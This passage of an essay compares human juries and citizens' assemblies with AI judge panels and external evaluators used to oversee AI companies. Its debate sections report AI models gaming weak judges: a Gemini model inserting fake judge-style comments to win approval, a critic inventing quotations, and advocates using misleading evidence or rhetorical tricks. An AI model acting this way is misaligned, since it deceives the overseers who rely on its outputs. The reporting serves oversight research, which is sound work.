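In one run, the copies of Llama started with almost identical estimates of the chance of COVID, about 60%, and at least one reached 93%. COVID was the correct diagnosis, but the copies were given no new symptoms. Llama changed its estimates more than the other two models did and was also the least accurate, so its growing confidence wasn't a sign of better judgment.

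Pokharel and Dantu explain the movement with a hidden "anchor", a belief that keeps pulling each copy towards it whatever its neighbour says:

new answer = old answer + α × (neighbour's answer − old answer) + β × (anchor − old answer)

Here α is the strength of the neighbour's pull and β is the strength of the anchor's. In the example with three models, suppose α and β are both 0.3 and every model has an anchor of 90%. After one round, the answers of 40%, 50% and 60% become 61%, 59% and 66%. Two of the three are above the original range, and with enough rounds they would all approach 90%. If each model's anchor were its own first answer, the answers would stay within the original range.

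The explanation works well for only one of the models. Pokharel and Dantu estimated the anchors from two runs of a case and used them to predict changes in the third. For Llama, the predictions explained 44% of the variation, compared with about 5% for the averaging rules. For Qwen they did no better than averaging, and for gpt-oss they did much worse. Pokharel and Dantu inferred the anchors from the models' answers, not from their internals, so nobody knows whether anything inside Llama corresponds to an anchor.

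The result also depends on how big a jump has to be to count. If two points above the range is enough, all three models made the jump in about 75% of runs. The experiment measured confidence in a correct diagnosis, which isn't quite the same as taking a more extreme position on a disputed question.

Other evidence is mixed. Pokharel and Dantu cite He and colleagues (2026), who found that models' opinions mostly followed the stubborn-averaging rule, which would keep them inside the range. They also cite Chuang and colleagues (2024), whose networks of models tended towards accurate agreement and split into camps only when the prompt told them to favour evidence for what they already believed. In the experiment where agents lost critical facts, Wan and colleagues gave each agent a starting position, but the agents' final positions still depended on the underlying model's leanings.

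Mixed membership is harder to arrange on an AI panel than on a human one. A person who opposes immigration already holds that view and may know arguments that other members don't. Telling one copy of a model to argue that an output is safe changes its first answer, but its later answers may return to the position it would have taken without the instruction. Using different models might give a better mix, if their leanings differ.

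### Scoring how dangerous an output is

Suppose a company asks five people to judge a health chatbot's answers and blocks any answer whose median harm score is 6 or more. Scoring harm from 0 to 10 is safer than estimating how many people an answer might harm or what the harm would cost. Those estimates have no upper limit, so one reviewer who imagines an extreme outcome could pull the whole panel upwards, just as a juror who wants to award $20 million can.

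Reviewers also need to agree on what the numbers mean. The company could give them a few reference cases, such as wrong opening hours for a pharmacy (1), a dose of hay fever medicine that would make someone drowsy at work (4), and advice to sleep off a suspected heart attack (10). Reviewers would then decide which cases the new answer falls between. The cases should cover the whole scale, because a list of mostly disasters could make a moderately dangerous answer look harmless.

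Each reviewer writes down a score for the answer before the discussion. If the scores are 4, 5, 5, 6 and 7, the median is 5 and the company would allow the answer. After the discussion, the reviewers privately score it again. If they give it 6, 7, 7, 7 and 8, the median is 7 and the company would block it.

The company should keep both medians and ask everyone who moved what changed their mind. If, for example, one reviewer knew that the recommended drug is dangerous with a common blood pressure medicine, the whole panel had a good reason to move. If nobody can name a fact or argument that was new to them, a second panel should score the answer without hearing what the first one decided.

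With a record of many cases, the company can see how discussion usually changes the panel's scores. If scores of 7 tend to become 8 and scores of 3 tend to become 2, the panel is moving towards extremes, as the mock jurors did when they rated punishments. If nearly all scores go up, it has a severity shift. The company should look mainly at cases that start near the middle, since a score of 9 has almost no room to rise. It should also include some answers whose danger doctors have already established, to check whether the second median is closer to the truth than the first.

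If the company thinks that missing a dangerous answer is much worse than blocking a safe one, lowering the threshold from 6 to 5 would be a better way to be cautious than relying on a severity shift. The company could choose how cautious to be and apply the same standard to every case, instead of depending on who spoke most forcefully that day.

Reviewers from the same safety team may share worries and overlook what patients lose when a chatbot refuses to help. *The Empty Chair* explores using language models to raise perspectives missing from a discussion. Before the team votes, a model could present the strongest case for allowing the answer, though a person who has depended on the chatbot for advice may know things that the model would leave out.

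Recording the first scores is easy with a panel of AI judges, but a bounded scale gives less protection. Llama's jump from 60% to 93% was on a scale that stops at 100%. So the company should also ask each judge to reconsider its score alone, for as many rounds as the panel would have talked. If the scores climb as much as they do in discussion, the judges aren't persuading each other, and the extra rounds are only making each model more confident in its own leaning. In that case the company should use the median of the first scores, unless a judge has pointed to a specific danger that the others missed.

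## Who should choose the panel, and how?

Mixed membership can keep a panel from drifting to an extreme, but someone has to choose the members. Courts draw names by lottery and then remove people who seem unsuitable. Organisers of citizens' assemblies adjust their lotteries so that members resemble the population. AI companies usually appoint their own outside reviewers, which finds experts quickly but lets a company choose who reviews it.

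### How courts remove jurors

An American court draws potential jurors at random from a list of residents, usually based on voter registration and often on driving licence records too. If the list leaves out many poor people, the jury pool will too, even though the draw is random. Potential jurors are then questioned in a process called voir dire.

Lawyers can ask to dismiss a prospective juror who can't be impartial (a challenge for cause) or strike one without giving a reason (a peremptory challenge). In most federal felony trials, the prosecution has six peremptory challenges and the defence has ten.

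Peremptory challenges let lawyers remove potential jurors whose bias they suspect but can't prove, but they also make discrimination easy. When Kentucky tried James Batson, a Black man, for burglary, the prosecutor struck all four Black people in the pool, and an all-white jury convicted him. In *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), the US Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors may not strike jurors because of their race. It later applied the rule to defence lawyers and to strikes based on sex.

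A Batson objection has three steps. The defence points to signs of discrimination, such as a run of strikes against Black jurors. The prosecutor then gives a reason that has nothing to do with race, and the judge decides whether it is the real one. The second step is easy to pass. In *Purkett v. Elem* (1995), a prosecutor said he had struck a man partly for his long, unkempt hair, and the Supreme Court held that the reason given at this step doesn't have to be plausible.

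The judge is supposed to catch false reasons at the third step but can rarely prove what a lawyer was thinking. Over Curtis Flowers's six trials, prosecutors struck 41 of the 42 Black potential jurors they could have struck. The Supreme Court overturned his last conviction in 2019. Justice Marshall had predicted in *Batson* that discrimination would continue until courts abolished peremptory challenges. Arizona has since abolished them.

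### What a jury's racial mix changes

In *On Racial Diversity and Group Decision Making* (2006), Samuel Sommers tested the effect of a jury's racial composition. Six-person mock juries in Michigan considered a sexual assault case with a Black defendant. Some juries were all white, and others had four white and two Black members.

| | All-white juries | Mixed juries |
|---|---|---|
| Average deliberation | 38 minutes | 51 minutes |
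| Case facts discussed | 26 | 30 |
| Factual errors | 7 | 4 |
| White jurors favouring guilty before discussion | 51% | 34% |

White jurors in mixed groups raised more facts and made fewer errors than white jurors in all-white groups, so the Black jurors' contributions don't explain all of the difference. White jurors in mixed groups were also more lenient before discussion began. Knowing who else was in the room may have made them more careful. The experiment used only about thirty juries and one case, but its error counts are valuable because they measure the quality of a discussion without assuming a correct verdict.

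In *The Impact of Jury Race in Criminal Trials* (2012), Shamena Anwar, Patrick Bayer and Randi Hjalmarsson studied verdicts in more than 700 felony trials in two Florida counties between 2000 and 2010. They compared jury pools that had Black members with pools that didn't, rather than comparing the juries themselves, because lawyers choose whom to strike with the case in mind. A pool had about 27 people, few of them Black, and whether it had any Black members on a given day was largely chance.

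| | Black defendants convicted | White defendants convicted |
|---|---|---|
| No Black people in the pool | 81% | 66% |
| At least one Black person in the pool | 71% | 73% |

One Black person in the pool was enough to remove the gap. That person sometimes sat on the jury. Even when they didn't, they could affect who did, because a prosecutor who struck them had one fewer strike to use on someone else. The study can't show which verdicts were correct. But the strength of the evidence shouldn't depend on who answered a summons that day, so at least some defendants got a different result for a bad reason.

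### Simulated juries

A simulation can separate the ways diversity might help, because the programmer decides what each juror knows and what the right verdict is. In *How Diversity Helps Jury Decisions*, Grim, Singer and colleagues create 100 reasons for each trial. Each reason has a strength between 0 and 1 and points at random to guilt or innocence. The defendant counts as guilty if the reasons for guilt are stronger in total.

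Grim and colleagues simulated juries of twelve, running each set-up 10,000 times. Each juror starts with 15 reasons and believes whichever side those reasons favour overall. For example, a juror with three reasons for guilt of strength 0.2, a fourth of strength 0.05, and one reason for innocence of strength 0.35 leans towards guilt by 0.3. At each step, a random juror states one of their reasons at random, and everyone who hears it remembers it. Deliberation ends when all twelve agree.

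In one version, half the incriminating reasons were available only to group A and half the exculpatory ones only to group B. Juries were right most often with six members from each group. When the evidence of innocence was much stronger than the evidence of guilt, three members of group B were enough to come close to the best success rate. In another version, the groups had access to different reasons that didn't favour either side. Mixing the groups helped a little, because fewer jurors brought the same reasons.

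Surprisingly, making it harder for the groups to hear each other made juries more accurate. With six jurors in each group and perfect communication, juries were right 78.6% of the time. When jurors heard a reason from the other group only 10% of the time, juries were right about 83.5% of the time. These juries took longer to agree, so by the end the average juror knew 45.1 reasons instead of 36.4.

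The benefit therefore came from hearing more evidence before agreeing, and a panel might get it more simply by requiring everyone to state their evidence before the first vote. Real panels could also gain less than simulated ones. Grim and colleagues' simulated jurors never forget a reason or question a witness's honesty, and the Scottish mock juries talked for longer when they had to be unanimous, but didn't raise more points. Grim and colleagues don't claim that their results lead directly to any policy.

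### Two lotteries for one assembly

Unlike a court, an assembly's organisers can't order people to attend, so they usually hold two lotteries. They first invite randomly chosen households, and people who want to take part reply with details such as age, gender and education. The organisers then choose among these volunteers at random, subject to quotas for those traits.

The quotas are necessary because volunteers are unrepresentative of the population. Climate Assembly UK invited 30,000 households in 2019, and about 6% replied. According to *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021), about 63% of the volunteers were in the highest education category, compared with 27% of the population.

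Quotas correct imbalances only in the traits that organisers measure. Suppose half of a city's residents distrust AI companies, and 2% of this group accept an invitation to an assembly on AI, compared with 4% of everyone else. Only a third of the volunteers will distrust AI companies. If distrust is equally common at every age and level of education, quotas on age and education won't correct this imbalance. The organisers could ask about trust and add a quota for it, as Climate Assembly UK did for concern about climate change. Paying members and providing childcare also helps, because fewer people have to decline. But the distrustful people who accept may still differ from those who decline.

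### Ten volunteers and four seats

Suppose ten people volunteer for a panel of four. Seven have degrees and three don't, but half of the city's adults have no degree, so the quota is two graduates and two non-graduates. A plain lottery would give everyone a 40% chance. With the quota, the seven graduates compete for two seats, so each has a 29% chance. The three non-graduates compete for the other two, so each has a 67% chance. No lottery can give all ten the same chance and still meet the quota.

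With one quota, the fairest method is to hold a separate lottery in each group. It becomes harder when quotas overlap. Suppose that six of the graduates and one of the non-graduates are under 40, and that the panel must also have two members under 40 and two over. Only two kinds of panel now meet both quotas:

- two younger graduates and two older non-graduates
- one younger graduate, one older graduate, one younger non-graduate and one older non-graduate.

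An organiser who always chose two younger graduates and two older non-graduates would meet every quota, but the older graduate and the younger non-graduate would have no chance of being selected. Flanigan and colleagues' algorithm looks for a lottery that makes the lowest chance of selection as high as possible. In this example, that lottery picks a panel with one person of each kind two times in seven.

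| Volunteers | Chance with the education quota | Chance with both quotas |
|---|---|---|
| Six younger graduates | 29% | 29% |
| One older graduate | 29% | 29% |
| One younger non-graduate | 67% | 29% |
| Two older non-graduates | 67% | 86% |

Using that mixed panel more often would raise the chances of the older graduate and the younger non-graduate but push those of the six younger graduates below 29%. Once the algorithm has raised the lowest chance as far as it can, it does the same for the next lowest, and so on.

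A real assembly has far too many possible panels to list, so the algorithm starts with a few and repeatedly searches for another that would make the lottery fairer, stopping when none exists. In data from ten assemblies, an earlier method that filled the seats one at a time left some volunteers with almost no chance of selection, while the new algorithm gave them much better odds. Organisers had used it for more than 40 assemblies by 2021. They can publish a numbered list of panels and draw the winning number in public, so people don't have to trust a computer's random choice.

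### What selection means for an AI panel

A developer who sets up an AI judge chooses a model family, along with the methods and many of the blind spots of the company that made it. The developer also chooses the training data, which matters because a model with extra training on security reports may notice flaws that a general model misses. The developer then writes a prompt specifying what to look for and decides what the judge can see, which might be only a program, or also its test results and the reasoning of the model that wrote it.

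None of these choices guarantees useful variety. Kohli found that models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. Judges with different information may lose facts in discussion, as Wan and colleagues' agents did.

Developers can also remove unsuitable judges. A court would dismiss the defendant's sister from a jury, and a developer could exclude any judge from the same model family as the model it is judging. That would be a challenge for cause, because the developer can state the reason in advance and apply it to every case. Dropping a judge after seeing that it rejects too many of the company's products is closer to a peremptory challenge, which a lawyer can make without giving a reason.

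### Do personas create real diversity?

An easier way to vary a panel is to give copies of one model different personas, such as a nurse, a security engineer and a worried parent. In *ChatEval* (2023), Chan and colleagues found that AI judges who debated answers evaluated them better when the judges had different roles than when they all had the same role. A persona can lead a judge to consider something it would otherwise overlook.

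A persona may not represent the people it describes. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2025) compared four models with 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities. When told to answer as a member of a group, the models often gave answers closer to what outsiders imagine the group would say than to what its members said. The models' answers also varied less than real people's. A panel with a "blind user" persona could therefore repeat sighted people's assumptions while appearing to have consulted blind people.

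Adding detail to personas doesn't necessarily help if a model invents it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, used personas to simulate American voters. The more of each persona a model had written, the further the simulated votes moved towards the Democrats. The added detail made the personas look more individual, but the model's biases had shaped them.

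Wan and colleagues' experiment supports the same conclusion, but only indirectly, because the instructions it gave agents weren't full personas. Assigned positions didn't override the underlying model's leanings, and using different models preserved more facts than telling agents to be stubborn.

Personas are probably most useful as checklists. Telling a model it is a pharmacist may prompt it to look for dangerous drug combinations, but it can't supply information about a combination missing from the model's training data. A developer can test for real diversity by running the same cases on panels with identical prompts, with personas, and with different models. The personas are worth having only if they make the panel's verdicts more accurate. Lower error correlation isn't enough, since judges that guess at random also make unrelated mistakes.

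### Evaluators whom the company appoints

AI companies themselves invite the best-known human panels that oversee them. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, had started to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic wants evaluators to be expert and independent, which rules out owning shares in the company or depending on it financially.

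Sizov (2026) describes the terms in a Ukrainian news report on the announcement. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

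OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Each has its own task. METR, for example, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (a stage in which a model learns from rewards) and can set its own priorities within that run.

The published terms for two of OpenAI's assessors, Transluce and Apollo Research, are narrower than METR's at Anthropic. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describe these terms, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) includes more of Apollo's.

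| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's risk staff | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected evaluations | Four months with selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| Limits on publication | No veto | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally | Employees' statements need OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof |
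| What the company may redact | Narrow categories set in advance | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| May the evaluator discuss redactions? | Yes | Yes, if they meaningfully affected its conclusions | Yes |

Transluce also needs OpenAI's approval for the staff it sends, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are reasonable grounds for a challenge for cause, but OpenAI, the company under review, decides whether they apply. However, Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, will publish a list of the access OpenAI refused, and will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

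Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI companies closely, welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the programme falls short of the employee-level access that chief executive Sam Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also called the pilot much more restrictive than he promised. Transluce agrees that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. The terms are still better than those of June 2026, when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and had to get its post approved by the company's communications and legal team.

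### When the evidence stays inside

The right to publish a conclusion is less useful if outsiders can't check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not only the narrow categories it had announced in October.

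A committee of the British House of Commons asked for the full report. On December 4, White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, refused because the missing material could help other AI developers. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by December 11. He argued that trade secrets can be kept out of the newspapers without being withheld from a parliamentary committee.

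METR's independence is also in dispute. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, pointed out that METR has disclosed strong social ties between some of its staff and people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. An accountant with such ties to a client might have to step aside. None of this shows that METR's judgments are biased, and its openness about the redactions is some evidence that they aren't. But doubts about an evaluator's independence matter more when readers can't see the evidence and have to rely on that independence.

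Money could create similar doubts, because an evaluator that hopes for more work from a company has a reason to avoid upsetting it. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic said that it and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, and acknowledged that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluators. Goodfire's role at OpenAI is less like a judge's, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz compares it to contract work.

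### What a lottery would add

A lottery makes it harder for a company to choose a sympathetic panel. Suppose three of ten qualified evaluators are lenient, and a panel of three decides by majority vote whether a model is safe to release. A company that picks the panel itself can always give lenient evaluators a majority, whereas a random draw would give them one about 18% of the time.

| How the panel is chosen | Chance of a lenient majority |
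|---|---|
| The company appoints whomever it likes | Up to 100% |
| Lottery among all ten | 18% |
| Lottery after the company strikes four strict evaluators without giving reasons | 50% |
| Lottery after an independent office removes two lenient evaluators who own shares in the company | 0% |

A few peremptory challenges can undo much of a lottery's protection, while challenges for cause can strengthen it. The last row reaches zero because only one lenient evaluator remains. The example assumes that most qualified evaluators are strict and that the company knows which ones are lenient, which it may not. If nearly all of them have friends at the company, drawing three at random won't help much. A lottery also wouldn't stop a company from withdrawing access. Preventing that takes a law or a binding contract.

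Drawing members from the whole population would go further, because most people have no ties to AI companies. It would also give the panel a claim to represent the public that no group of appointed experts has. That claim matters most when a decision depends on values, such as how much risk to accept in exchange for a useful product. People seem to like the idea of having a say in such decisions. In a 2020 Pew survey cited by DemocracyNext, an average of 77% of people across France, Germany, Britain and the United States thought it important for governments to create citizens' assemblies.

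The main drawback of random selection is the panel's lack of expertise. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only a finished model could not have caught problems such as this year's Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Finding such problems means searching training records and monitoring systems, and randomly chosen residents wouldn't know where to look. They might still be able to judge the evidence once experts found it, as jurors do with forensic evidence.

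Confidentiality is the other problem, though courts already trust randomly chosen people with secrets. A federal grand jury, which decides whether to charge someone with a serious crime, has 16 to 23 residents who hear evidence in private and may not reveal it. But a detail of how a company trains its models could be very valuable to a rival, and each extra panel member is another person who might leak it. It is much easier for a company to screen six METR employees and give them company laptops than to supervise a hundred members of the public.

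An oversight body could divide the work between technical evaluators and a larger panel of residents. It could draw the evaluators by lottery from a list of qualified people. An independent office would decide who belongs on the list and who has a conflict of interest. The evaluators would see the confidential evidence and report their findings in writing. The residents could then question them and advise whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Because the residents would depend heavily on the evaluators' report, it would help to draw two technical teams by separate lotteries and let the residents hear where the teams disagree.

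## Can a panel judge arguments from advocates more skilled than itself?

Residents who question technical evaluators about an AI company would be doing much the same job as jurors, who listen to professional lawyers and to expert witnesses who know far more than they do, then decide whom to believe. Courts rarely learn whether a verdict was right, so researchers have mostly compared juries with professional judges.

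### Would the judge have agreed?

For *The American Jury*, Kalven and Zeisel asked judges what verdict they would have reached in 3,576 criminal trials from the 1950s. *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2005) repeated the comparison for 318 trials in the four courts of the hung-jury study. Judges agreed with juries in 78% of the earlier trials and 75% of the later ones, counting each hung jury as half a conviction and half an acquittal.

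| | 1950s trials | 2000–2001 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Both convict | 64% | 62% |
| Both acquit | 14% | 13% |
| Judge would convict, jury acquits | 19% | 19% |
| Judge would acquit, jury convicts | 3% | 6% |

Most disagreements between judges and juries seem to arise because juries want stronger proof than judges do. When judges rated the strength of the prosecution's evidence in the middle of a seven-point scale, they would have convicted about 65% of the time, but juries convicted only about half the time.

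If jurors often misunderstood complicated evidence, they should disagree with judges more in complicated cases. Eisenberg and colleagues found little sign of this. Judges and juries agreed in 76% of the trials where the judge rated the evidence as simple and 81% of those where the judge rated it as moderately complex. But they agreed in only seven of the 13 trials that the judge rated as highly complex. Thirteen trials are too few to show much, but they most resemble the cases an AI oversight panel would find difficult.

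Agreement with a judge also doesn't show that a jury is accurate, because both can be wrong. Suppose a judge and a jury agree in 75 trials out of 100, and each is right in about half of the other 25. If they are both right in all 75, each is right about 88% of the time overall. If they are both wrong in 25 of the 75, each is right only about 63% of the time. Some agreement would also occur by chance. Judges in the later trials would have convicted 81% of defendants and juries convicted 68%, so verdicts drawn at random in those proportions would agree 61% of the time.

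The judge and jury also hear the same lawyers. An advocate skilled enough to mislead them both makes them agree more.

### When the experts disagree

Mock trials show more directly what jurors do with evidence they can't follow. In 1996, Cooper, Bennett and Sukel showed people a mock trial about whether industrial chemicals had caused an illness. An expert with impressive credentials was more persuasive than one with weaker credentials when the testimony was complex, but credentials made little difference when it was simple, because people could judge what the expert said.

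Courts rely on the other side's expert to expose bad science. Levett and Kovera tested this in 2008 by giving mock jurors a trial transcript with either sound or flawed expert testimony, sometimes followed by an opposing expert. The opposing expert made jurors more sceptical of expert testimony in general, but no better at telling flawed testimony from sound. That is a warning for AI debate, which depends on a judge recognising a flaw once an opponent has pointed it out.

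Some courts let jurors take notes or question witnesses. Heuer and Penrod tested both practices in a field experiment on 160 real trials, which they published in 1994. Jurors who could ask questions felt better informed, but there was no clear evidence that their questions helped uncover the truth. Taking notes didn't distract jurors, despite some lawyers' fears, but it didn't measurably improve their memory either.

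### One adviser or two debaters

Researchers usually compare AI debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for an answer and the judge can ask it questions. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), judges answered questions about stories that only the AI systems debating them could read. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and AI judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% without help. In consultancy, stronger advisers won more agreement from judges but made them less accurate, according to *Confirmation bias* (2025).

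Part of that result came from a gullible judge. The speaker in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* said the AI judge had agreed with the single adviser about 90% of the time. Follow-up work with a better-calibrated judge still found that debate worked. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points.

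*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, coding, logic and images. Debate beat the single adviser on every task when the experimenters assigned the adviser a side at random. This is a harsh test of advisers, since they must defend a wrong answer half the time. When the judge could see everything the debaters could, debate often did little better than letting the judge answer alone.

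Like all these experiments, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used one judge for each decision. It tested whether debate could help people who already had strong opinions. The 68 judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, assessed factual claims, such as the claim that homemade masks block the virus less well than surgical masks. They could question the AI debaters and advisers, which could cite scientific sources.

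| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All judges, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| All judges, single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream judges, single adviser | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical judges, single adviser | 59.3% | 64.3% |

A single adviser arguing for the truth led judges who were wrong to switch to the right answer 75% of the time, but one arguing for a falsehood led judges who were right to give up the right answer 51% of the time. The advantage of debate was clear for mainstream judges but not statistically significant for sceptics.

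Rahman and colleagues also gave AI judges personas based on people with these beliefs. These judges were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 69.8% for judges without personas. Some of this may again be recall of training data instead of skill at following a debate.

### When a panel hears the debate

In the study by Carro and colleagues, people chose between a true and a false statement, heard from one or two AI advocates, and chose again. About half the participants started with a false belief about the topic, which explains why some groups began below 50% accuracy.

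| How people judged | Before the AI arguments | After the AI arguments | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| One person, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Majority vote, debate | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Vote weighted by confidence, debate | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |
| Discussion among people, debate | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Discussion with two AI models, debate | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

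Hearing the debate improved accuracy more than combining votes did. The people whose votes Carro and colleagues combined were individually right about 61% of the time after the debate, so a majority vote added little. A majority of three independent judges with that accuracy would be right 66% of the time. Weighting votes by confidence may work better, because people who were at least 75% confident after the debate were right 74% of the time, though a gain of three points in a study this size could be chance.

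AI judges had mixed results. Debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, which narrowly missed statistical significance. For the panels, Carro and colleagues told some judges to start from a true belief about the topic and others from a false one. Adding judges didn't reliably help. Requiring three copies of Claude to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49% to 44%, mainly because panels that began with a well-informed majority became less accurate.

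On panels of copies of one model, a judge who was alone in its answer gave up a correct answer 26% of the time and a wrong one 18% of the time. On panels of different models, such a judge gave up a correct answer 19% of the time and a wrong one 26% of the time. Discussion also raised the accuracy of seven-member mixed panels from 58% to 64%. The judges on mixed panels also had different personas, so the improvement may not have come from using different models.

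### Criticism that a judge can check

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examined when an opponent helps. One AI model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a single weaker AI judge decided whether it was right. Unlike in most earlier experiments, neither the solver nor the critic had to defend an answer it hadn't chosen.

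The critic helped in three of the five pairings of models, where judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected about the same share of correct ones. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising a correct solution. The judge also checked the work less often after the critic responded, and weighed the criticism as testimony instead of testing whether it was true.

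A judge can check a critic's claim that "this program fails when the list is empty" by running the program, whereas "this program is unreliable" is only another opinion, much like the opposing expert's testimony in Levett and Kovera's mock trials. Elasky and colleagues studied only five pairings, and a computer could check the answer to every task. Debate may help less with decisions such as choosing between safety proposals, where AI judges scored near chance on TASTE.

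### How AI advocates differ from lawyers

A trial lawyer knows more law than the jurors, but jurors can usually understand the events in dispute. AI advocates may know far more about the whole subject than anyone on the panel. The panel then depends on the opposing advocate to find mistakes, and a long argument can contain a mistake that even an equally capable opponent can't find. For example, the opponent may know that a 500-step proof reaches a false conclusion without knowing which step is wrong.

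*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) studied one-to-one conversations, in which the AI has no opponent. It found that AI models were as persuasive when arguing for falsehoods as for truths if the listener was unsure. Falsehoods were less persuasive only when the listener was already confident in the truth, and members of a panel that knows less than the advocates will often be unsure.

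Lawyers can also lose their licences for misconduct, and witnesses who lie under oath can go to prison. AI debaters face no such penalties. Their developers can punish lies during training, but only those that someone detects, and many misleading arguments contain no lies. Liu and colleagues told their AI debaters to stick to the facts of a detective story, then rewrote one side's speeches to use an early anchor, logical fallacies, jargon or extra length. These tricks shifted the verdicts of people judging alone by 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them, whether or not that side was right.

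Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so a trick chosen at random would probably have a smaller effect. But training selects tricks in a similar way, because it rewards whatever wins. The study also couldn't show which of the four tricks worked.

Perhaps the biggest difference from court is that an AI debater may argue thousands of cases before the same judge and change a little after each verdict. A jury hears one case and disbands, so a lawyer can learn what persuades jurors in general but can't practise on the ones who will decide the case.

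### Thousands of cases before one judge

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, rewarding it based on the approval of a single weaker Gemini model that stayed fixed throughout training. They used an answer key only to measure how often the solutions were correct.

Without an opponent, the model won more and more approval, but its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. It had learned to add comments written as if by the judge or a critic. These appeared in about 90% of its solutions when training was 30% complete, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

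With a critic that trained alongside it, the model reached 74.7% accuracy and stayed close to that level. Training directly on the answer key produced 77.3%. The critic raised peak accuracy only slightly, but preventing the later fall matters more, because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

The critic could exploit the judge too. When the researchers made the judge weaker, the critic invented quotations and falsely said that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply made the weaker judge's verdicts more reliable but made no difference with the stronger judge.

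In August 2026, researchers rebuilt the pixel experiment from the original debate proposal to test advocates of different skill. The single judge was a small image classifier that saw only four of an image's 36 squares. An adviser that could see the whole image labeled it, then chose the four squares that would make the judge most confident in that label. In the debate version, an opponent chose two of the four squares to make the judge less confident.

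The researchers lowered an advocate's skill by making it pick at random from its best options. With a fixed judge and no opponent, the adviser named fewer images correctly as it became more skilled, and its accuracy fell by between 3 and 23 percentage points on all six sets of images. There are 58,905 ways to choose four squares, and a skilled adviser can find one that makes a wrong answer look right. When the adviser faced an opponent, accuracy ended between 4 points below and 2 points above its starting level.

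But debate barely beat an ensemble of the same judge, which averages the judge's opinions over every possible set of four squares. The best debate result was less than three points higher than the ensemble's, and the difference was under one point on four of the six sets of images. The opponent seems to have stopped the adviser from choosing misleading squares but done little else to help the judge.

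When the researchers trained the judge on evidence the advocates had chosen, the single adviser did about as well as the debaters. This may be partly because you can learn a lot about a picture of a shoe from randomly chosen squares. You would learn much less from random lines of a long legal contract, so an ensemble might do badly there and a good opponent might be more useful.

### Rotating the judges

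Juries disband after each trial, and a developer could copy this by drawing a judge at random for each case. Suppose there are nine possible judges, and a debater discovers a trick that fools four of them. If one of those four judges every case, the trick always works. If the judge is drawn at random each time, it works 44% of the time, so training still rewards it. If all nine judges decide by majority vote, the trick never works unless it eventually fools a fifth judge, after which it always works.

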